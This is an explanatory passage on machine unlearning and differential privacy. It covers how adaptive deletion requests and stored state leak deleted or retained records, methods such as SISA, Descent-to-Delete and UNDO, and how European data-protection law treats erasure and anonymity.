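The attacks in the previous section needed a copy of the earlier model. But an observer who never saw that model can still learn about a deleted record if other people saw it and made deletion requests in response. Requests that depend on earlier published models are called adaptive. Certificates usually don't cover them, because they treat the retained data and the forget set as fixed in advance. They also cover only one update, whereas a hospital may have to handle requests for years.

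### How the remaining records reveal a deleted one

Chourasia and Shah show the problem with a very small database. Each record is −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the published model is the sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. An observer knows this rule and knows that −2 and 2 were in the original data, but not whether the third record was −1 or 1.

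| Original records | First published sum | Records deleted | Sum after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

The observer sees only the last column but can still identify the third record. The hospital deleted this record and retrained perfectly in both cases, so the unlearning epsilon is zero. The certificate holds because it compares the updated model with retraining on the same retained data. But the deleted record determined which data remained. If the third patient had never taken part, the first sum would have been 0 and the final one −2, so a record of −1 still changes the result after its deletion.

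Chourasia and Shah also describe a more realistic case. If a published model reveals that one person was in the training data, many members of that person's group may ask for deletion. A later model that represents the group poorly then reveals that the person belonged to it.

### Requests that break sharded retraining

In the example with sums, the update matched retraining, but retraining itself leaked information. Adaptive requests can also stop an update from matching retraining. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) showed this for SISA, which splits the data into parts at random and trains a model on each.

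Suppose the data contain 3,000 patients, each recorded twice, and SISA splits the records into three parts. Each part's model is a lookup table that gives the diagnosis of any patient it contains and no answer for anyone else. The system takes a majority vote, so it gives the right diagnosis only for the patients whose two copies landed in different parts, which is about 2,000 of them.

Exactly those 2,000 patients then ask for deletion. SISA removes their records and retrains the parts, but each of the other 1,000 patients still has both copies in the same part, so the system gets all 1,000 wrong. Full retraining would draw a new split and get about 667 right. An observer can easily tell these outcomes apart, so the certificate is invalid at a small delta, however large epsilon is.

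The requests did this damage because they depended on the random split, which SISA draws once and keeps. Methods that draw their randomness after the request avoid the problem. Gupta and colleagues include the Newton-step method of Guo and colleagues in this group, but it draws its noise during training. Suppose someone who knows the data uses the published weights to work out whether the noise in one direction is positive. They then have Anna's record deleted if it is and Ben's if it isn't. If Anna's record is deleted, the noise in that direction is certain to be positive, whereas retraining would make it positive only half the time. That factor of two is more than an epsilon below 0.69 allows.

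Gupta and colleagues repair SISA by using DP to protect the system's internal randomness instead of the patients' records. The hospital publishes only noisy majority votes, which reveal little about the split. Requests based on those votes also reveal little about it, because post-processing preserves DP. The split of the remaining records is then almost as random as a new one, so the guarantee for requests fixed in advance also holds for requests that react to the published votes.

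The theorem behind this repair gives only a weak guarantee. If the published votes are private with epsilon ε and there are k parts, adaptive requests add about ε²k to the certificate's epsilon and e^(−ε²k/2) to its delta, ignoring constants and a smaller term. To keep the added delta at one in a million, ε²k has to be about 28, which makes the added epsilon far too large to give meaningful protection. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds will not give useful values in most realistic settings.

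Each prediction also uses up some of the privacy budget, and when it runs out, the hospital has to retrain everything with a new split. With a total budget of 0.5, an epsilon of 0.01 per prediction and a delta of one in a million, the budget runs out after 22 predictions.

In experiments, far less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop one attack, though a better attack might still succeed. Gupta and colleagues applied SISA to three image datasets and published the model trained on each part of the data. They guessed that each training image belonged to the part whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the images assigned to half of the parts. Under full retraining, the targeted models would be less accurate than the others half the time, but with SISA the frequency differed detectably from one half. Modest noise during training removed the detectable difference and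 reduced accuracy only slightly.

### What the system keeps between updates

Many unlearning methods save time by storing partial results. If these still contain traces of a deleted record, every later release may reveal a little more about it. A certificate that covers each release separately doesn't limit how much the releases reveal together.

Chourasia and Shah construct an example in which a hospital publishes how many of its patients have a disease, plus random noise. The hospital also keeps a secret count of deleted patients who had the disease, divides it by the number of updates so far, and adds the result to the published figure. The added amount never exceeds 1, so noise of the right size gives every release a valid certificate. But a deleted patient who had the disease shifts release j by 1/j. With epsilon at 1, her worst-case privacy loss at that release is 1/j. If she was deleted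 at the first update, her total worst-case loss passes 5 after 83 releases and grows without limit.

Chourasia and Shah conclude that a patient observer will eventually identify the record, but their proof shows only that the worst-case loss has no limit. The average loss from the jth release shrinks much faster, roughly as 1/j², and adds up to about 0.66 nats over infinitely many releases. By Pinsker's inequality, an observer who starts from even odds can then reach at most 79% accuracy.

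A simpler system does support their conclusion. Suppose the hospital adds 1 to every count if a particular deleted patient had the disease, and 0 if she didn't. Each release has the same certificate as before, but an observer who knows the retained data can average out the noise. After 100 releases, the observer would correctly infer whether she had the disease more than 99.9% of the time.

The danger therefore depends on how quickly the stored traces fade. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) describes a method that can store noise-free weights in secret. After each request, the hospital takes a few training steps from those weights on the current data and publishes a copy with fresh noise. For strongly convex losses, every update shrinks the traces of earlier deletions by a constant factor. If the factor is ten, the KL divergence falls a hundredfold from one release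 to the next, and all later releases together add only about 1% to what the first reveals.

Neel and colleagues also define a stricter version, perfect unlearning, which requires the whole stored state to be indistinguishable from the result of retraining. Chourasia and Shah instead forbid hidden state. Later models then depend only on the first model after the deletion and on data that no longer include the deleted record, so they can't reveal more about the record than that first model does.

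### Privacy for those who stay protects those who leave

To deal with adaptive requests, Chourasia and Shah also changed the reference. The model published after a deletion must be close to some random output that never depended on the deleted record, or on requests that the record influenced. They measure closeness with the Rényi divergence of order q,

R_q(P‖Q) = 1/(q − 1) · ln(average of (P(w)/Q(w))^q over models w drawn from Q).

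As q approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of q give more weight to rare outputs with a large privacy loss.

Their main theorem has two conditions. The system must meet the new definition with a bound of ε_dd when requests are fixed in advance. Training and updating must also be differentially private, with a Rényi bound of ε_dp, for the records that are not being deleted. The system then meets the definition for requests that react to as many as p published models, with a bound of

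ε_dd + p · ε_dp.

Other people react to the published models while a patient's record is still among the retained data. The second condition works because, if those models barely depend on her record, the requests barely depend on it either, and the data that remain can't contain much information about her. A hospital can keep p small by handling requests in batches and publishing less often.

Chourasia and Shah also proved that some privacy for existing records is necessary. Suppose one test can guess from the first model which of two records a patient had, and another can tell from a later model which of two datasets the hospital used. Someone can run the first test and, depending on the result, replace the other patients' records to build one dataset or the other. Even after the patient's own record is gone, the second test recovers the first test's result from the later model.

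If each test's hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by 0.5, the combined attack has an advantage of 0.25. That rules out only bounds below about 0.03 when q is near 1, and below about 0.22 when q is very large. So the theorem shows that there is a limit to how much a system can leak about existing records, but it doesn't show that the hospital needs any particular level of DP.

The new definition gives meaningful protection only when epsilon is small, because it limits the divergence in just one direction. In the example with sums, the final figure was 2 or −2. A reference that produces each with probability ½ does not depend on the third record, and the real output is only twice as likely as it would be under this reference. The divergence is therefore ln 2, or 0.69, even though the figure completely reveals the record. With an ε_dp of 0.1, the theorem's bound exceeds 0.69 once people react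 to seven models. A hospital that meets both conditions still has more protection than this bound implies, because DP limits the odds in both directions.

### Deletions that expose everyone else

A series of deletions can also expose the patients who stay. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) begins with the median. If five patients are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 years old, the median is 50. If the 70-year-old's record is deleted and the hospital publishes the lower of the two middle ages, the figure becomes 40, the age of a patient who did not request deletion.

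One could blame the median for this, since it reveals someone's exact age even without deletions. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed tasks that are safe until deletions begin. In one of them, adapted here to a hospital, the published figure is the number of diagnosis codes whose patient count leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. A single patient changes this figure by at most 1, so a little noise makes one release differentially private. The attack assumes that each code has at most one real patient and that the attacker has registered fake patients under every code, always in multiples of three.

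1. The attacker deletes two fake patients under each code of interest. The remaining fake patients leave a remainder of 1, so the total leaves 2 only if a real patient has that code.
2. The hospital publishes the new figure, which now counts how many of the chosen codes belong to real patients.
3. The attacker deletes one more fake patient under each chosen code, which restores the multiples of three, and asks about other codes.

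After enough rounds, the attacker can reconstruct nearly all the real patients' codes, unless the error in each answer is about as large as the square root of the number of codes. This version of the attack needs a huge number of fake patients, but Cohen and colleagues prove that for a modified task, any number that grows with the dataset, however slowly, is enough. Perfect retraining doesn't prevent the attack, so no definition that perfect retraining satisfies can rule it out.

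DP across all releases would prevent it, but would greatly reduce accuracy on some tasks that are easy with one private release. Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker rule, under which someone who makes deletion requests may learn no more about the remaining data than the first model and the deleted values already reveal. Exact sums satisfy this rule, since anyone can subtract a known value. Cohen and colleagues criticise Chourasia and Shah's definition for ruling out exact sums, but exact sums are also what revealed the deleted record at the start of this section. A hospital that wants to protect both the patients whose records were deleted and those whose records remain can't rely on the weaker rule alone.

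### The same noise for both guarantees

Chourasia and Shah meet both of their conditions with noisy gradient descent. After each deletion, they continue training from the current model, as Langevin unlearning does. The noise hides each remaining record, and the noise and new training steps together erase the deleted one.

For smooth, convex losses with a penalty on large weights, the update needs at least

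4κ · ln(ε_dp/ε_dd)

steps to protect the deleted record, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible curvature. If the two epsilons are equal, no steps are needed, just as private training already covers deletions in advance. The hospital also needs enough steps to make the model accurate again. The table shows the required steps for 10,000 patients and 10 weights, with κ = 10, q = 30, ε_dp = 1 and ε_dd = 0.01.

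| Task | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Train from scratch | 454 |
| Protect the deleted records | 185 |
| Restore accuracy after one deletion | 157 |
| Restore accuracy after 100 deletions | 224 |

One update achieves both aims, so the hospital needs 185 steps for one deletion and 224 for a hundred, both less than half the steps of full training. The number of steps needed to protect the deleted records doesn't grow with the size of the batch, but the definition protects each deleted patient separately, not the group as a whole.

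The final error is of the same order as the lowest any DP method can achieve, so deletion doesn't reduce accuracy further. But the hospital still has to accept the accuracy loss from DP, which Golatkar and colleagues had hoped to avoid by protecting only the forget set. Adaptive requests remove much of the advantage of that approach, because protecting the forget set now requires some privacy for everyone else.

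Chourasia and Shah also prove a version for non-convex losses. It is impractical for large networks because the number of steps it requires grows with the number of weights, and exponentially with the ratio of the largest possible loss to the noise variance.

### How costs grow over many requests

Under DP composition, if there are a hundred releases with an epsilon of 0.1 each, the total epsilon for a patient whose data stays in the dataset is at most 10. In unlearning, the errors left by earlier updates can also add up, as they do with the Newton step of Guo and colleagues.

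Descent-to-Delete avoids this growth when the loss is strongly convex. Suppose each deletion moves the ideal weights by 1 and each update halves the distance between the model's weights and the ideal ones. The distance after successive updates is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and it never exceeds 1. Noise that covers a distance of 1 is therefore enough for any number of requests.

Neel and colleagues call an algorithm strong if the time per update stays constant or grows at most logarithmically, and weak if it grows faster. The table gives the number of training steps for the i-th request in several versions of their method.

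| Loss | What the hospital stores | Steps for the i-th request |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Secret noise-free weights | Constant |
| Strongly convex | Only the published noisy weights | Grows with log i |
| Convex | Secret noise-free weights | Constant, but with lower accuracy |
| Convex | Secret noise-free weights | Grows with i², with higher accuracy |

Giving up the secret weights therefore has only a small downside when the loss is strongly convex. For other convex losses, Neel and colleagues found no useful method that works without secret weights.

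The proof can affect the guarantee for repeated requests as much as the algorithm does. *Langevin Unlearning* doubles the Rényi order q in its analysis at every request, so ten requests multiply it by 1,024. With Gaussian noise, the divergence bound is proportional to q, so it also grows exponentially with the number of requests. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* instead tracks the distance between the weights, which grows at most linearly. If each update halves this distance, it never exceeds twice the shift from one deletion. The divergence depends on the squared distance, so it stays below four times its value for a single request.

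The paper tested this on 100 successive deletions from logistic regressions trained on about 10,000 images, with epsilon set to 1. With batches of 128 images, its method needed about 2% as many training passes as Langevin unlearning and Descent-to-Delete, at similar accuracy. However, delta was 1/n, which is far too large for patient records. The guarantee also assumes that requests don't react to published models, and the paper leaves such adaptive requests to future work.

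### How people might really choose to leave

The examples in this section involve people who follow strange rules or cooperate with an attacker. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) study more ordinary motives. They compare people who see every updated model before deciding whether to request deletion with people who see only the first. They also compare people who act alone with groups that pool their knowledge, such as a writers' guild whose members vote to withdraw their novels together.

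They trained an image network on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and deleted 9,000 of them in batches, retraining each time. In some runs, they ranked the images by how confidently the model classified them, or by how exposed they were to membership inference, and deleted the highest-ranked first. Updating these rankings after every batch hardly changed the final accuracy. In other runs, they first deleted the images that contributed most to accuracy. Accuracy fell to 62.7% when this ranking was updated after every batch, but only to 81.6% when it was fixed at the start, close to the 83.2% after random deletions.

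These results suggest that privacy-minded people who react to each new model would do little extra damage to its accuracy. But Cianfarani and Cohen did not measure what the models leaked about deleted records. They also count requests as non-adaptive if people have seen only the first model. In the example with sums, people reacted only to the first published figure, and their requests still revealed the deleted record.

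The drop to 62.7% may also depend little on reacting to models. As defined, the updated ranking depends on the remaining data, so someone with the full dataset could plan all the deletions in advance. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that, under full retraining, the most damaging group that knows all the data gains nothing from seeing later models.

A leak can also happen without anyone behaving like an attacker. Suppose a newspaper reports that the hospital's model exposes Anna as a member of a small support group, and half the group then asks for deletion. An observer who missed the report, but knows how such groups react, could infer from a later model that Anna's record had been in the data. If the hospital had trained its first model with an epsilon of 0.1 and a negligible delta, her record could have made such a report at most 1.105 times as likely, and the deletion requests would reveal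 almost nothing about her.

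## Information that other records still carry, and what the law asks for

The guarantees discussed so far concern particular records. But people usually ask for deletion because of something a record reveals, and other records may reveal the same thing.

### One address in three documents

Suppose a company trained a language model on web pages, and three of them give Anna's home address: her own page, a local news report and a neighbour's post. Anna asks the company to delete her page from the training data. The company retrains from scratch without it, so the unlearning epsilon is zero. The new model can still give out her address, because it learned the address from the other two pages. The retraining reference learned from those pages too, so the certificate holds.

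DP would have limited what the model learned from all three documents. Suppose the company had trained with an epsilon of 0.5 per document and a delta of zero. By group privacy, the three documents together have an epsilon of 1.5. If a model trained without them had a one in 10,000 chance of naming the right house when asked once, a model trained with them would have a chance of at most about 4.48 in 10,000. Anna wouldn't have to ask for anything, and nobody would need to know which documents mention her.

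The protection weakens as the address spreads.

| Documents with the address | Epsilon for all of them together | Highest chance that the model gives the address |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.016% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.045% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

DP therefore protects a rare fact whichever pages it appears on, but it gives no useful protection to an address that appears on twenty pages. Unlearning covers only the pages that somebody identifies. If Anna found all twenty and the company retrained without them, the chance would fall back to 0.01%, which private training at this epsilon can't guarantee.

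Some private training methods limit the combined effect of everything one author wrote, rather than the effect of a single document. This hardly helps Anna, because three different people wrote the pages about her. With an epsilon of 0.5 per author, the total epsilon for her address is still 1.5.

Finding every page is difficult. Liu points out that a single fact can appear in news articles, books and casual messages, each time in different words. A search for Anna's street name would miss a page that describes her house as the blue one beside the bakery. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty with photographs. A company needs recognition software to find the pictures of one person, and the software makes mistakes. The company must also decide whether to delete family photographs that include relatives who never asked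 for deletion, or pictures that show the person only in the background.

### Related records and general patterns

Records can also overlap because they result from the same event. Suppose Anna caught an infectious disease and gave it to four relatives, and the hospital trained a model on everyone it treated for the disease. Deleting Anna's record leaves four others that suggest what she had. If the hospital trained with an epsilon of 0.5 per patient, the five records together have an epsilon of 2.5. An observer who starts from even odds that the disease reached the household can become 92% confident that it did.

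This doesn't contradict DP's promise to Anna, which covers only the effect of her own record, not the effect of her having fallen ill.

Both guarantees also allow conclusions drawn from the data of thousands of unrelated people. The smoker in Dwork and Roth's example would still pay the higher premium if the researchers deleted his record, because their finding about smokers would still hold.

A language model can apply such a finding to a named person. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. A user who enters public details about that person, such as age group and address, may get a correct answer about their health. In Anna's case, a model that never saw her address might still have learned that most nurses at her hospital live in staff flats on one street. Anyone who mentions her job when asking where she lives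 could then get the right street.

More noise could prevent this only by hiding the combined effect of all those nurses' records. That much noise would also keep a hospital from learning from its patients that smoking causes cancer.

### Removing only what a record added

One defence of unlearning is that Anna's request covers only what her page added to the model. Golatkar and colleagues included this idea in their 2019 definition, so guessing that a deleted face had two eyes doesn't count as a leak.

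They also proved that the average KL divergence between the updated and reference models limits the mutual information between any attribute of the forget set, such as the address on a deleted page, and whatever an attacker computes from the weights. Mutual information measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In Anna's case, someone who knows the two retained pages already knows her address, so the mutual information is zero even if the model outputs the address for everyone who asks.

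Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting-MarI*, defend this narrower aim with an example from copyright. A company has trained a model on two newspapers' reports of the same event but has permission to use only one. Xu and colleagues argue that the company should remove the phrasing, style and details found only in the unauthorised report, which they call marginal information, and keep the facts that both reports contain. Methods that try to remove everything in the unauthorised report also damage knowledge that the company may lawfully use.

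Marginal information is the distance between two averages of the model's next-word predictions, one over retained texts and the other over a mixture of retained and forgotten texts. The method trains the model to shrink this distance while keeping its predictions on retained texts close to the original ones.

This distance doesn't compare the model with a retrained one. Suppose the retained texts are about law and the forgotten ones about cooking. A model retrained without the cooking texts would still predict different words after the start of a recipe than after the start of a contract, so the measure would detect marginal information in a model that never saw the recipes. A low value also doesn't show that the model is close to a retrained one.

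Xu and colleagues prove limits on detection, but these can be loose. If the marginal information is 0.0001 nats, an observer who sees one predicted word can tell which average it came from at most 50.7% of the time. A real detector looks at whole passages and checks whether the model predicts a forgotten text suspiciously well. For this case, the theorem compares the model's score for the text with the score the same text would get if the model's input were a retained text instead. With equal amounts of both kinds of text, and every word in the passage given a probability of at least 1%, the theorem allows a gap of 5.7 nats per word, a factor of almost 300 in probability. The limit is even looser when the passage contains words with lower probabilities.

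The newspaper example also suits the defence unusually well because copyright protects the way a report is written but not the facts in it, as Bogen and colleagues explain. The newspaper therefore has no claim to the shared facts. Anna, however, is complaining about the fact itself. She doesn't mind if the model imitates her prose, but she wants it to stop revealing where she lives to strangers.

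Still, one reason to remove only marginal information is that the news report and the neighbour's post belong to other people, who may have good reasons for keeping them in the training data. If one request could remove a fact from every source, a politician could have a scandal removed from a model by requesting the deletion of his own blog. Whether Anna can have the other two pages removed is a separate question from her right to withdraw her own.

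The marginal information in a page also has to be measured against the data that remain after earlier deletions. Each of the three pages adds nothing new about where Anna lives while the other two remain. If all three authors asked for deletion and the company compared each page with the other two, it might conclude that none of the requests required a change. Retraining after each request avoids this mistake because each deleted page is left out of the retained data, so the address disappears when the third page is removed.

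### Requests that name a fact or an ability

Anna is more likely to ask a company to make its model forget where she lives than to send it a list of web pages. But a request to forget a fact doesn't specify the neighbouring datasets that DP compares or the retained data that unlearning needs. Someone first has to decide which training texts count as being about her address, and each choice gives a different retrained model to use as the reference.

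Liu asks whether a model that has to forget Joe Biden must also forget the colour of his cat. He thinks formal guarantees are unlikely for requests like this, because nobody can say exactly which parts of trillions of words such a request covers. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, removing only the copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man leaves photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, while removing everything about spiders, comic books, and the colours red and blue would take out far more than anyone wanted.

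They also give a real example, the image generator CommonCanvas, whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. The model learned the character from these photographs and, when asked for Mickey Mouse, could still draw something that closely resembles him.

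A company can instead try to stop the model from revealing information it still contains. Liu describes instructing a model to pretend it has never heard of Harry Potter. That works for someone famous, but to hide an obscure person's address, the company would have to put the address in the instructions, and the model might then repeat it. A filter that blocks the address has to store it too. Bogen and colleagues call such methods suppression, distinguish them from removing the data's influence, and stress that success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other.

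Developers also want to remove whole abilities, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The forget set then consists of examples of the ability, and these may never have been in the training data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied this kind of removal in a small language model trained on English and Korean. They trained it to copy the outputs of a second model that had seen only English, until the outputs matched almost exactly. When they later trained both models on Korean text, the first one learned Korean much faster, so its weights still held traces of Korean that its outputs had not shown.

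Their remedy, called UNDO, uses weight noise. It starts with a model whose Korean another method has already suppressed. It then damages a copy of the model by replacing the suppressed weights w with

(1 − α) · w + α · β · N,

where N is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α sets the amount of damage and β the scale of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of the usual starting noise. Finally, the damaged copy learns to imitate the suppressed model. This restores the abilities that the suppressed model still shows, and Korean isn't one of them.

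At the strongest setting, UNDO made the unwanted ability as hard to relearn as it is for a model trained from scratch on filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation. Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than the scale of the noise, β. In a test on dangerous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity, they set α to 0.25 and β to zero, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. The knowledge still became harder to relearn, and scores on a general-knowledge test fell by about 5%.

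Shrinking the weights doesn't protect privacy, because anyone can multiply them by 4/3 and get the old ones back. The training that follows doesn't guarantee privacy either, because the copy learns from the answers of a model trained on the unwanted data, and those answers may carry traces of particular documents. Even when UNDO adds noise, the amount isn't based on the effect of any one record, so no epsilon can be calculated. The method can make a model much worse at Korean without limiting what it reveals about one Korean document. Certified removal of that document would limit what the model reveals about it while leaving the model's Korean as good as before.

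### Control or confidentiality

Suppose Anna's neighbour copied the address from her page into his own post on the same website. Should deleting her page also affect his post? Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022) compare two answers in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*.

An earlier definition, called deletion-as-confidentiality, requires that nobody can tell whether a user deleted her data or never used the website. A private file store can meet this standard, but a public message board can't because other users have read her posts. The definition forbids showing a person's data to other users even if that person never requests deletion.

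Their own definition, deletion-as-control, lets a service use Anna's data freely until she asks for deletion. After that, her data may affect the service only through what other people have already done with them. The test is to send all the other users' messages, unchanged, to an imagined copy of the website that Anna never joined. The copy would still contain the neighbour's post with Anna's address, so the real website may keep that post, but it has to delete Anna's page because the copy wouldn't have one.

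When a service uses random noise, the definition's test is whether different noise could have produced the same result without Anna. Suppose 50 of the hospital's patients have asthma, and the hospital adds noise of 7 and publishes 57. Anna, one of the 50, then asks the hospital to delete her record. Without her, the count would be 49, and the noise would have to be 8 to give the same figure. If the noise follows a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve) scaled for an epsilon of 0.1, a value of 8 is about 90% as likely as a value of 7. The hospital can therefore leave the figure unchanged, provided that it deletes Anna's record.

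Cohen and colleagues prove that private training satisfies their definition in the same way, so a hospital that destroys its dataset after training can ignore deletion requests and still meet it. Thudi and colleagues have argued that unlearning is not well defined if the model's owner can meet the definition by doing nothing. Cohen and colleagues disagree, because there is almost nothing to remove if a record had almost no influence on the model. They think the same reasoning fits data-protection law, which gives people no right to have properly anonymised data erased.

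### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions for purposes such as some research. Machine-learning researchers often assume that this right extends to models trained on the data. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers and regulators are still debating this, and that it would be extreme to read the law as requiring an entire model to be destroyed at one person's request.

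How much the company must do may depend on why a person objects. If it never had consent to use Anna's page, retraining without the page could settle the complaint, even if the model can still infer things about her from data the company holds lawfully. If she objects to strangers learning her address, the company has to keep the address out of the model's answers. Courts have sometimes accepted suppression alone. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

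The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has addressed the related question of when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that such models are not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in their weights. Regulators have to judge each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting training data about a person must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

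This test concerns what people can get out of a model, so the model retrained without Anna's page isn't anonymous if it outputs her address when asked, even though its unlearning epsilon is zero. Like DP, the test covers everyone in the training data, whether or not they have requested deletion. If the company had trained with an epsilon of 0.5 per document, it could argue that a chance of 4.48 in 10,000 is insignificant. It couldn't make that argument from epsilon alone if the address appeared on twenty pages.

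In July 2026, the EDPB published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* for public consultation. The guidelines cover anonymous data in general and set out three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, and data that fail one need further analysis. An attack counts if its results are precise and reliable enough to single a person out and treat them differently.

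An epsilon limits how reliable an attack can be, so it could serve as evidence under these criteria, but the legal test is different. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, by the law firm Sidley (2026), explains that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on what each can realistically do with them. DP's limits hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, so a model with a large epsilon might still be anonymous in law if nobody likely to hold it could carry out the attack. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, notes that the draft gives no advice on when to use DP.

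The draft guidelines don't settle whether an epsilon can count as erasure. The EDPB states that the draft gives no guidance on laws that may require an organisation to erase the original data. DP could still help a company indirectly. If a regulator accepted that private training had made the model anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to the model, and the company would only have to erase Anna's page from its stored data. Cohen and colleagues wrote that whether DP's outputs are personal data remained unresolved in general, although the US Census Bureau, Facebook and Google had all used DP to argue that they complied with privacy laws.

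A company with only an unlearning certificate can't easily take this route, because the model may still contain personal data about everyone who stayed. The company would have to persuade a regulator that making the model nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one counts as erasure, and agree on how close the two must be. Liu asks who should decide which values of epsilon and delta are sufficient. He suggests that lawmakers could avoid the problem by requiring companies to retrain periodically and handle each period's deletion requests together.

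Unlearning has a clearer advantage when a company should never have had the data. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the photo app Everalbum that required algorithmic disgorgement, a remedy that takes away the benefit a company gained from improperly collected data. Suppose a company trained a model with DP on 10,000 people's photographs without their consent. It would still keep everything the model learned from them as a group, whereas retraining without their photographs would leave a model that had learned nothing from them.

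Cohen and colleagues argue that DP shouldn't protect a company from this remedy. But Achille and Soatto, two of the three researchers behind the 2019 argument, have since written with colleagues that DP is in many ways the "gold standard" of disgorgement. European law may be more lenient. The EDPB considers that if a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the model's later use.
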